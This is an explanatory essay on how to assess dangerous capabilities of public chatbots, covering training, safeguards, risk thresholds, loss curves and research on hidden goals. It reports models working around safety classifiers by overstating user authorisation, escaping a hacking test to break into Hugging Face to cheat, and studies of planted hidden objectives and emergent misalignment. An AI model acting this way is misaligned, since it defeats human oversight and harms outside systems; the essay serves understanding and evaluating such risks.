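# How worried to be about chatbots: judging the evidence for dangerous capabilities in publicly released conversational AI

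## What a public chatbot is and what would make one dangerous

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Each runs on a language model, which is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The model is first trained to assign probabilities to the next piece of a text, then trained further to be useful. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, researchers, governments and developers have asked whether such a product could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, by breaking into the computers that run a power grid, or by doing damage that nobody asked for. An ability counts as a dangerous capability when it removes or weakens an obstacle on a credible path to serious harm. Proving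 a theorem doesn't meet this definition, however impressive it is, but explaining to a beginner why a laboratory culture keeps dying might.

Public chatbots have a very large audience. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) put OpenAI's products at more than one billion weekly users in early September 2026. By late that month, the company was citing 1.2 billion for ChatGPT, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Google announced on 11 August that Gemini had passed one billion monthly users, though EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026) notes that the company did not say by how much. These are the companies' own counts, a monthly figure is easier to reach than a weekly one, and many people must be counted in both. With 1.2 billion weekly users, a problem that affects one user in a million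 each week would affect 1,200 users a week.

The public models are also far more capable than the one that made ChatGPT famous. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during testing the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. A thousand copies of it, working together, also put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, in 30 hours. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes another demonstration, in which Fable coordinated more than 1,000 copies for eight days to build a prototype operating system. Developers also have stronger models that they have not released.

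### The layers of a chatbot

In pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers collect a vast body of text, cut it into short pieces called tokens, and have the network assign a probability to every possible next token at each point. Wherever the real next token got a low probability, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights so that it would get a higher one. Over trillions of tokens, the average error, known as the training loss, falls. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards released with the previous Claude generation, lists the sources of that model's text as the public internet, public and private datasets, and the output of other models. The pretrained model can continue any document in that document's own style. It has learned a good deal of virology and computer security from its text, but it isn't yet an assistant. If it is given only a question,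 it may well continue with a second question, as an exam paper would.

Further training turns the network into a chatbot. In some of this training, people or other models write good answers, and the network learns to make similar answers more probable. In reward training, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be another model, itself trained on the choices of paid workers who compare answers, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Reward training can teach skills that no example demonstrated, but it also reinforces whatever the grader accepts, including tricks the grader doesn't detect. Most chatbots also learn to refuse harmful requests during this further training. Developers keep a "helpful-only" version without that part of the training to test what the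 model could do if it never refused.

A product then adds instructions and safeguards to the model. The company places the instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation. Anthropic found that the safety passages in the system prompt on Claude's own website improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Separate models called classifiers monitor the conversation. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the classifiers in Claude Fable 5 looked for dangerous requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. The app sent flagged requests to a weaker model and notified the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

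The outer layers matter enough that Anthropic sells one set of weights as two products. Fable has strict safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to anybody, while Mythos relaxes some of them for organisations that the company has vetted. How dangerous Claude is therefore depends on the product. A model with open weights comes without these layers, and anyone can download it and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who drew up a safety research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, put such models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability.

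Tools are the last layer. A model without tools can only produce text, which a person has to act on, but a model with a command line and a network connection can act without that person. A program can run the model in a loop, carrying out each command the model writes and feeding back the result so that the model can write the next. This arrangement, called an agent, can take hundreds of steps without human involvement. Bengio and colleagues stress that agents, unlike earlier systems, directly affect whatever they are connected to. Agents are now in ordinary use at work. Friar reports that OpenAI's research division uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour.

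### Capability, propensity and safeguards

How much harm a chatbot might do depends on its model's capabilities, its model's propensities, and the safeguards in place. Capability is what the model achieves when someone tries hard to get its best performance. Propensity is how often the model does something of its own accord in given conditions. A safeguard is anything that stops a capability from turning into harm, such as a trained refusal, a classifier or an account ban. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) set out an early and influential testing plan based on the difference between capability and propensity, with one set of tests for whether a model could cause extreme harm and another for whether it would.

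Capability, propensity and safeguards can each be present without the others. For the weapons tests on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave outside experts in biological and chemical defence an early helpful-only snapshot, which had almost no safeguards but still declined occasionally. The experts used it to develop catastrophic scenarios, which they then rated as largely feasible. The model was capable of helping but showed no sign of a propensity to kill, because it helped only when people asked it to.

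A model can have a propensity for harm without the capability to carry it out. For example, a hobbyist could train a small model on violent forums and run it on a laptop with no filter, and every conversation could end with a threat to exterminate humanity. The transcripts would be horrible to read, but the plans in them would not work.

A safeguard alone reveals little about what the model behind it can do. A landlord's help-desk bot, for example, might run on a weak model behind a filter that blocks any mention of viruses. If it refused to tell a tenant whether flu spreads through the vents, the refusal wouldn't show what the model can do. Products with strong models also refuse harmless requests. Anthropic set the classifiers on Fable 5.1 with a wide margin, knowing that they would block some of these requests.

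Propensity is a rate, so measuring it requires counting all the completions checked as well as those in which the model misbehaved. In internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. The company judged that the model did this to complete the user's task and not to pursue a goal of its own. At that rate, ten million completions could include up to a thousand such cases, plus any that monitoring missed.

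Trained refusals are hard to classify in this scheme. They are a disposition of the model, and Shevlane and colleagues accordingly list resistance to malicious users among the things that propensity tests should look for. But it is simpler to count them as safeguards, because further training can remove them without removing the capability. The same paper suggests, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse or bad propensities. That makes sense for a developer deciding what precautions to prepare, but it gives only an upper bound, and probably a loose one, on the danger of a product that already has safeguards in place.

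### Three routes to harm

A person may misuse the model for their own aims, in which case the danger depends on what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. Bengio and colleagues report that misuse has grown steeply, above all in cyberattacks and in sexual images made without consent.

The model may also act harmfully itself. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test of hacking skill had escaped their closed environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get information that would help them cheat on the test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treats the episode as a case where capability and unwanted behaviour multiplied each other. Nobody had asked for an attack on Hugging Face, and a model without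 the skill could not have carried one out. The models had tools and were being tested, with no ordinary user chatting to them, so the episode is more relevant to agents than to chatbots. Disclosures of incidents in hacking tests led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by badly behaved models from "very low" to "low".

A chatbot can also harm its user through the conversation itself. If it agrees too readily, it can confirm a delusion or encourage someone in despair. Developers now test for this, and Anthropic's system card has sections on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. The chatbot needs no rare skill to do this kind of harm, only fluency and a tendency to agree, and the harm grows with the number of vulnerable people who use it. This harm is serious, but it differs in kind from the extreme risks that Shevlane and colleagues describe, which involve tens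 of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Evidence about one route to harm is only weak evidence about another. For example, a transcript in which a chatbot flatters a lonely man into believing he is a prophet shows that the developer's training failed to control the model's behaviour. That is somewhat relevant to the risk of models acting on their own, but it doesn't show whether the model can answer virology questions correctly.

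### Stating a worry so that evidence can bear on it

The claim that "chatbots can help make bioweapons" is hard to test. It is obviously true in the weak sense that an encyclopaedia can help too. If it is meant in the stronger sense that frightens people, it leaves out almost all the details that matter, including who is making the weapon.

CSIS suggests a picture that helps. A harmful outcome lies behind a gate at some height, and an actor climbs towards it on a ladder, some of whose rungs (money, training, equipment, contacts) are already in place. AI adds rungs. What matters is whether the ladder now reaches the gate, and for whom. Taken out of the picture, a testable worry has five parts: the outcome, the actor, what the actor already has, the obstacle that the model removes, and the obstacles that remain. Here is the bioweapons sentence in that form, with details that are one choice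 among many:

> Within a year, a person with an undergraduate science degree, working alone with $50,000, an internet connection and a paid subscription to a public chatbot, makes and releases a known virus that kills more than 10,000 people. The chatbot plans the work and explains what went wrong, so the person doesn't need an experienced virologist. The person must still get past the chatbot's safeguards, obtain starting material from suppliers who may screen their orders, equip a laboratory, learn the manual skills, confirm that the product works, and spread it before anyone intervenes.

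Stating the claim this way makes it clear which evidence is relevant. In August 2026, according to CSIS, researchers used language models trained on genomes to design viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised nearly 300 designs and recovered 16 that worked. The result is remarkable, but it is barely relevant to the claim above, because the work took expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening. It would be relevant if the claim were about a well-equipped laboratory with bad intentions instead of a lone graduate.

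How dangerous a chatbot is depends partly on who uses it. When people tested Mythos 5.1 on weapons tasks, it gave dose figures that turned out to be guesses and made errors of scale by a factor of ten or more. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while other users carried them into their later work. An expert's success with a chatbot is therefore weaker evidence of what a beginner could do than it may seem. Uplift trials, which compare people who work with a model against people who work without it, provide better evidence about beginners.

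The same statement can go into numbers. Each step has a probability given that the earlier steps succeeded (the upright bar reads "given"), and the risk from one person is their product:

P(catastrophe) = P(attempt) × P(materials | attempt) × P(working virus | attempt, materials) × P(mass casualties | all of the above)

Suppose, using invented figures, that ten people a year make a serious attempt at a virus attack, and one in five of them gets the materials and a laboratory. Without a chatbot, 1% of that group produces a working virus, and one release in ten causes mass casualties. The expected number of catastrophes is then 10 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.002 a year, or one in 500 years. If a fully cooperative chatbot raised the 1% to 3%, the yearly figure would triple to 0.006. But if only a quarter of these people got past the chatbot's safeguards, the chance of a working virus would be 0.25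 × 3% + 0.75 × 1% = 1.5%, and the yearly figure would be 0.003.

So a model can make one step much easier and still leave the total small, as long as other steps stay hard, and a test of how well people write laboratory plans helps estimate at most one term. But the probabilities have to be conditional. Somebody determined enough to obtain the materials is probably also better than average at the laboratory work, so multiplying average success rates would give too low a total. Dividing a path into many steps can also make anything look safe, since ten steps at 50% each give less than one in a thousand. And a chatbot may raise several terms at once. It might find a supplier, explain a failed experiment and increase the number of people who try by making the whole project seem manageable.

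### Marginal and absolute risk

In the example, the absolute risk is 0.003 a year, which is the risk with the chatbot in the world. The marginal risk is what the chatbot adds, 0.003 minus 0.002, or 0.001. Marginal risk is the natural measure for judging a particular product, because it excludes what textbooks, search engines and skilled criminals could already do. CSIS recommends it for that reason, and asks what a model adds to "the tools an actor already possesses".

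But those tools now include last year's chatbot. If each new model is compared with the previous one, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose each release raises the yearly chance of catastrophe by 15%, too little for most studies to detect. After ten releases, the chance is about four times as high (1.15 to the tenth power). The invented 0.002 has become 0.008 without anyone approving a dangerous step. The same problem arises across companies. If five developers sell equally capable models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change almost nothing.

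Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rulebook for catastrophic risks, shows a developer facing this problem. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's reason is that the world could be less safe if one careful company stopped while others carried on. The policy acknowledges the danger in this approach. When Anthropic relies on a marginal argument while the industry's absolute risk is high, it must publish its reasoning about competitors and get approval from its board and an oversight trust. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little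 to the risk from those others already sell.

The argument about competitors may be fair when deciding whether one company should release one model. But it can't be used to judge how worried the public should be, because the public bears the whole risk. Judging that requires a fixed baseline, either a world without chatbots or a particular year.

### Developers' thresholds

Most large developers now state in advance which abilities would require stronger protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies, nine of which set capability thresholds. These thresholds are worded much like a testable worry. The hacking threshold in the table comes from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026); a zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw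 that the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Threshold | Actor | What the model supplies | Outcome | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | People with a basic technical background | Significant help to make or obtain, and deploy | Chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential | None stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | Team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | A substitute for one of perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists | Harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | The best AI of 2023 |
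| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Meaningful assistance | A known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, weapons uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in reference scenarios | Additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |
| OpenAI, hacking, Critical | The model, without human help | Zero-day exploits, or whole attacks from a high-level goal | Compromise of well-defended critical systems | None stated |

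Where the companies state a baseline, it is fixed, which helps keep small steps from adding up unnoticed. The table has no column for the obstacles that remain because the thresholds mostly leave them out. Google DeepMind comes closest to including them with "expected harm", which implies that someone has accounted for how likely the remaining steps are to succeed. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* separates its two levels by the kind of danger. High capability could amplify existing paths to severe harm, while Critical capability could open new ones.

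A threshold describes what a model can do without safeguards, and companies deliberately err on the side of caution when applying it. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to be sure whether Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1, but treats it as if it has and applies the matching protections. It concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. So a headline that a chatbot "crossed the bioweapons threshold" may mean only that the company was unsure and turned on its classifiers as a precaution.

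OpenAI faced a similar situation in August 2026 with Astra, a model it was preparing for release. After a few days of results, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It had not found that Astra had reached that level, and testing was still under way. But it immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules, and set up monitoring of the model's agents for risky actions, including during training.

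## What the mechanics of a language model do and do not show about risk

Developers test a model to find out whether it has reached a threshold. Other people try to judge how dangerous it is without tests, from the way a language model works. Two popular arguments of this kind both start from something true about the mechanism. One is that a program that only predicts text can't be dangerous. The other is that the friendly text is a mask over an alien mind with plans of its own.

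### The training loss

Pretraining adjusts the network's weights to lower a single number, the loss. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, and a network with weights θ (theta), the loss is

> L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p_θ is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next, given all the tokens before it, and Σₜ adds up the terms for every position t. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so the minus sign makes the loss a positive number. With natural logarithms, a token that the network thought 50% likely contributes 0.69, one that it thought 1% likely contributes 4.6, and a certainty contributes nothing. Perplexity is another way of writing the same quantity: it is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. At a perplexity of 2, the network is on average as unsure as someone guessing between two equally likely tokens.

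A laboratory notebook might contain the line "the cells died because the incubator had run out of", followed by "gas". A network can get better at predicting that last word by learning some cell biology or by learning that this author always blames the gas supply. Either one lowers the loss, and the formula has no term for truth or harm. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a related caution from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove accuracy. A network that predicts a flat-earth forum well has a low loss on it because it has learned the forum's mistakes.

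### "It only predicts the next word"

The best-known version of this argument is in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how they tend to combine, without reference to what they mean. On this view, meaning connects words to something outside them, such as objects or a speaker's intentions. The training text contains only the words, so a network has never had access to those objects or intentions, however well it learns which words follow which. Readers supply the meaning themselves because people can hardly help seeing intention in fluent prose.

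Bender and Koller illustrated the idea a year earlier, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), with an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two castaways. It learns the patterns of their messages well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. Then the other castaway is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, and its answer is useless. When Bender and Koller gave the same question to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, its answers were useless too. If all language models are like the octopus, they should fail in any new situation, and a beginner who relied on one for dangerous laboratory work would get confident instructions that didn't work.

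Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned that language models can absorb prejudice from their training text, make extremist propaganda easy to produce and make mistakes that sound plausible. They cited the case of a Palestinian man whom police arrested after a translation program turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Their description of these systems supports the conclusion "it can't do anything dangerous" only if one also assumes that a network trained to predict words can only learn shallow facts about words, and that assumption is wrong.

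A training objective specifies what counts as success but not how the network achieves it. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small network to do addition in which the count starts again at 113, as hours do on a clock. At first the network memorised the sums in its training set and failed on the others, but after much more training it got those right too. When the researchers analysed the network's internal calculations, they found that it was turning each number into an angle and adding by rotation. Nobody had programmed any trigonometry, and the objective throughout was to give the correct next token a high probability.

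Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. From its internal activity they could read off which squares held which pieces, and when they altered this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. So a network trained only on text can learn something about the situation the text describes. Othello is much simpler than the real world, and the result doesn't settle whether a chatbot understands anything in the sense that interests philosophers. But a chatbot could help someone make a weapon without understanding in that sense, as long as its advice worked.

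Prediction is also just the first stage of training. Reward training then raises the expected score R(x, y) that a grader gives to the model's whole answer y to a prompt x:

> maximise E[R(x, y)], where y is drawn from p_θ(y | x)

This formula contains no human text to imitate. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the security researcher Carlini (2025) gives the example of phishing, fake emails that trick people into handing over passwords or money. Most phishing emails are bad, and a model trained to predict them would mostly write bad ones. Carlini worries that someone could instead train a model on success, so that whatever fooled people became more probable. Such a model would not be limited to the quality of existing phishing emails. It would still produce one token at a time, but we couldn't judge its ability by that, just as we can't judge a chess program's strength by the fact that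 it prints one move at a time.

In October 2026, language models produced results that their training text did not contain. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting a list of variables to true or false so that every one of many three-part conditions holds. The hypothesis was that any general method needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computer scientists usually assumed this was true and had based many other results on it, so a model that only repeated the literature would have repeated that assumption. OpenAI's models instead refuted it, with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a separate refutation whose core an internal Claude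 model found without human input.

These proofs don't by themselves show that models are dangerous. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Aaronson wrote that a model smart enough to be terrifying would surely be smart enough to prove deep theorems that people can't. If so, proving theorems is a necessary condition for one sort of danger, and models now meet it, but it isn't sufficient. In mathematics, a model can make thousands of attempts while a computer rejects the bad ones at no risk to anybody. A person growing a virus in a garage has no such checker, and each failed attempt may take weeks.

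Carlini distrusts the next-word argument partly because of his own experience with GPT-2. In 2019 he went to an OpenAI dinner about the model intending to argue that the company's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no damage, but he now thinks he was right for the wrong reasons, since it was harmless only because it was incompetent. The models of 2026 also began by learning to predict text, and some of them broke into Hugging Face in July, so that objective does not make a model safe.

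### Roles and hidden agents

Aaronson also called GPT an alien, though one of our own making. He meant something more like the spirit of all the words on the internet than a self with goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, uses the phrase "an alien mind" in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, to refer to abilities that are hard to predict. Neither is describing a schemer, so the claim that a language model has plans needs a separate argument.

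Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) that good behaviour in training could be weak evidence of good goals. Training acts on behaviour, so it would not directly detect goals that a network came to pursue internally. A network that pursued the wrong goal, and also represented the fact that it was in training, might behave well for as long as bad behaviour would lead to its being changed. This argument starts from the same premise that defeated the previous one, that the training objective does not determine which algorithm the network learns. But the premise only makes a hidden planner possible and gives no reason to think that training usually produces one. A polite transcript can't be counted as evidence of a hidden planner just because such a planner would also have been polite.

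The main rival view is that the model plays characters. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus compared a model trained on prediction to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to things that happen under those laws. The same model can continue a speech by a pacifist or by a murderer, and on this view neither character's aims belong to the model. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds applied the idea to chatbots in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They describe a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot has supposedly thought of an object. If the user regenerates its final answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies, because it had never settled on one. Similarly, a chatbot that says it fears being switched off may be continuing a familiar kind of story.

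There is good evidence that models contain something like a character. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant slipped security flaws into code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the examples contained the same code but the users had asked for flawed code for a class. A natural reading is that the first set of examples taught the model what sort of assistant it was. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found an internal pattern associated with toxic characters that controlled much of the effect.

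These results fit the role view better than the view that one fixed agent is behind every character, because a small change in the apparent character altered behaviour broadly. They don't rule out a mixture of the two. janus was writing about models trained only by prediction, and reward training over long tasks might turn a character that talks about reaching a goal into a system that reliably reaches it. A modern model can also write down its choice of object in its reasoning before the game starts, which gives it the commitment that Shanahan's chatbot lacked.

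An experiment to distinguish between the views would vary the story and the incentive separately. One version would give the model a goal that deceiving its user would serve, but leave out anything that sounds like a thriller. Another would keep the thriller elements and remove the incentive. If the deception depends on the story, the model is probably playing a part. If it depends on the incentive across many different stories and characters, even when deceiving makes the model worse at playing its assigned part, a stable goal becomes the better explanation.

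Researchers have also practised detecting a goal they planted themselves. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit known errors in the graders used in reward training, and to hide that it did so. Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. One successful technique was to have the model write the user's side of the conversation, where it revealed information that it withheld as the assistant. The planted goal shaped the model's behaviour in many settings, but it was tied to the assistant character.

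The dispute over whether a chatbot is playing a role or pursuing a stable hidden goal matters less for judging danger than it seems to. Shanahan and colleagues point out that someone tricked into sending real money would take little comfort from learning that the chatbot was only playing a role. But the two views predict different kinds of failure. If the chatbot is playing a role, it goes wrong when something prompts it to, so its failures should be scattered and often silly. If it has a stable hidden goal, its failures would all serve that goal and occur when there was a good opportunity.

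### Limits that do follow from the mechanism

The mechanism imposes the four limits in the table on a bare language model, but developers sell products that loosen all of them.

| Limit of the bare model | Where it comes from | Feature that lifts it |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights stay fixed between updates | Only training changes them | New versions, further training by customers, examples placed in the prompt |
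| It has no memory beyond the context | The current text is its only input | Saved notes, files, search through old conversations |
| It cannot act | Its output is a list of probabilities for tokens | Command lines, web browsers, agents |
| It does a bounded amount of computation per token | Every token passes once through the same layers | Written reasoning, many attempts in parallel |

Conversations with a chatbot don't change its weights, and a bare model starts every conversation from the same state. Contrary to a common belief, then, it doesn't grow more cunning with each person who talks to it. A long-running plot would have to be stored either in the weights, where only training could put it, or in notes and files, which people can inspect. But a plot may not need to be stored, because a model with a stable disposition could arrive at the same plan afresh in every conversation, much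 as two strangers will both run from a fire.

A language model performs roughly two operations per token for each weight in use. A model with 100 billion active weights therefore performs about 200 billion operations to produce the word "the", and the same number to produce a "yes" or "no" in answer to a hard question. Under standard conjectures, a single pass can't follow arbitrarily long chains of dependent steps. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that if the model can write intermediate results and read them back, and the length of this working can grow with the problem, it can in principle solve anything an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) time. Writing a hundred thousand tokens of working also increases the total computation in this example a hundred thousand times.

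This limit helps safety because people and monitoring programs can read any hard thinking that a model has to write out. The protection may be weakening. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, accepts that more capable pretrained models can do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it out. He adds that Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling the content of its written reasoning when told to.

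The cognitive scientist and AI sceptic Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026) that much of the latest advance probably came from code interpreters, automatic checks and the software around the model, more than from larger networks. He may well be right, but that is little reassurance about risk, because the public gets the model and the tools together. His argument does suggest that a safety claim based on the model alone should lapse when the developer connects the model to something new.

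### Why the loss does not show which skills will appear

The loss is an average over tokens, so very different changes in a model can lower it by the same amount. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a test text depend on hard reasoning, like the last line of a proof. If the network's probability for those tokens rises from 5% to 50%, the loss falls by 0.01 × ln 10, or 0.023. It would fall by about the same amount if the probability of every token rose from 40% to 41%. The first change would transform what the model can do, while the second might only reflect better prediction of details such as where programmers put spaces.

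Pachocki's post gives figures from real models. OpenAI tests its pretrained models on a fixed sample of its own code, which they have not trained on, and reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, started solving open problems in mathematics. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, these figures correspond to a typical probability for the right token of 37%, 40% and 47%. Hardly anyone could have guessed from a rise from 40% to 47% that the model would be able to do research mathematics. OpenAI acknowledges that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 without knowing what they will be.

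The same data contain a sharp bend. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, fitted two straight lines to 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple could be from four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). OpenAI attributes the bend mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and less to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers this possible but doubtful, and also mentions a concern that the older models cut text into tokens differently, which would make early and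 later scores hard to compare.

If the loss tracked danger, broad measures of ability should change trend when the loss does. Techkoll reports that two such measures, Epoch AI's capability index and METR's own, show no matching change. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers offered a tentative explanation: models also differ in how much they benefit from producing more tokens, and improvement in this respect can raise test scores while the loss barely changes.

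Earlier models show that capabilities can improve with almost no change in loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve and stressed that the measure leaves out reward training altogether. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Kaplan concludes that the loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. As thezvi observes, the loss changed little from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.2 in late 2025, so anyone who had watched only the loss would have missed the arrival of models that reason at length.

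A sudden fall in the loss is a good reason to test a model early and to look for new abilities, but a flat loss is not a reason to skip the tests. Neither helps much to predict which skill will appear next, partly because skills don't line up along a single scale. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* extends this objection to any treatment of intelligence as an amount. Even if the objection is right, the loss can still be useful, just as body temperature is useful to doctors although it doesn't measure health as a whole.

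### Sudden abilities and the ten-step task

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities really appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones did far better. On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, small versions of GPT-3 scored near zero, and scores jumped at 13 billion weights. The paper's worrying conclusion was that one can't predict such abilities by extending the curve for smaller models.

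Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that apparent jumps in ability as models grow often come from how the tests are scored. More than 92% of the sudden abilities they examined in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one of which gives no credit unless the whole answer is exactly right. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, the improvement became smooth. They also produced "sudden abilities" in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

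Small improvements in a model's accuracy at each step can greatly improve its success on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins the result. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰. It succeeds 11% of the time at 80% accuracy per step, 35% at 90%, 60% at 95%, and 90% at 99%. Gradual progress in single-step scores can therefore turn a model that usually fails into a useful one for someone who needs the finished product. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an OpenAI researcher similarly attributes the recent feeling of sudden progress to falling error rates at each step.

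Because progress on the underlying steps is smooth, someone who had measured the right steps beforehand could in principle have predicted the jump. But most harmful projects succeed only when every part works, and a weapon that is nine-tenths finished doesn't work. The jump is therefore not a mirage when judging these risks, even though a scoring rule that gave partial credit would remove it.

The example also shows why the same success rate means different things for different kinds of harm. A hacker whose failed attempts take little effort and go unnoticed can run the 11% model twenty times and have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Somebody with one batch of material and a month's work at stake has only an 11% chance. Error correction also matters. A model that is 90% accurate per step but corrects half of its own errors behaves like a 95% model, which raises its success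 rate from 35% to 60%. In practice, though, the steps are rarely independent. A misconception that spoils one step may spoil all of them, and then retrying helps little.

Progress also depends on the conditions of the test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time developers began using more reward training and longer reasoning. In the fourth, models had five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not have concentrated on that sort of setting. The finding is one more reason not to expect a single curve to predict everything.

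### Looking inside the network

If neither the objective nor the loss reveals what a model has learned, researchers can try to read it from the weights, which is the aim of interpretability research. Single artificial neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, addressed this by training a second network to describe the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in terms of millions of "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others. They then strengthened or suppressed features in the original model to see whether its output changed as they had predicted from the tracing.

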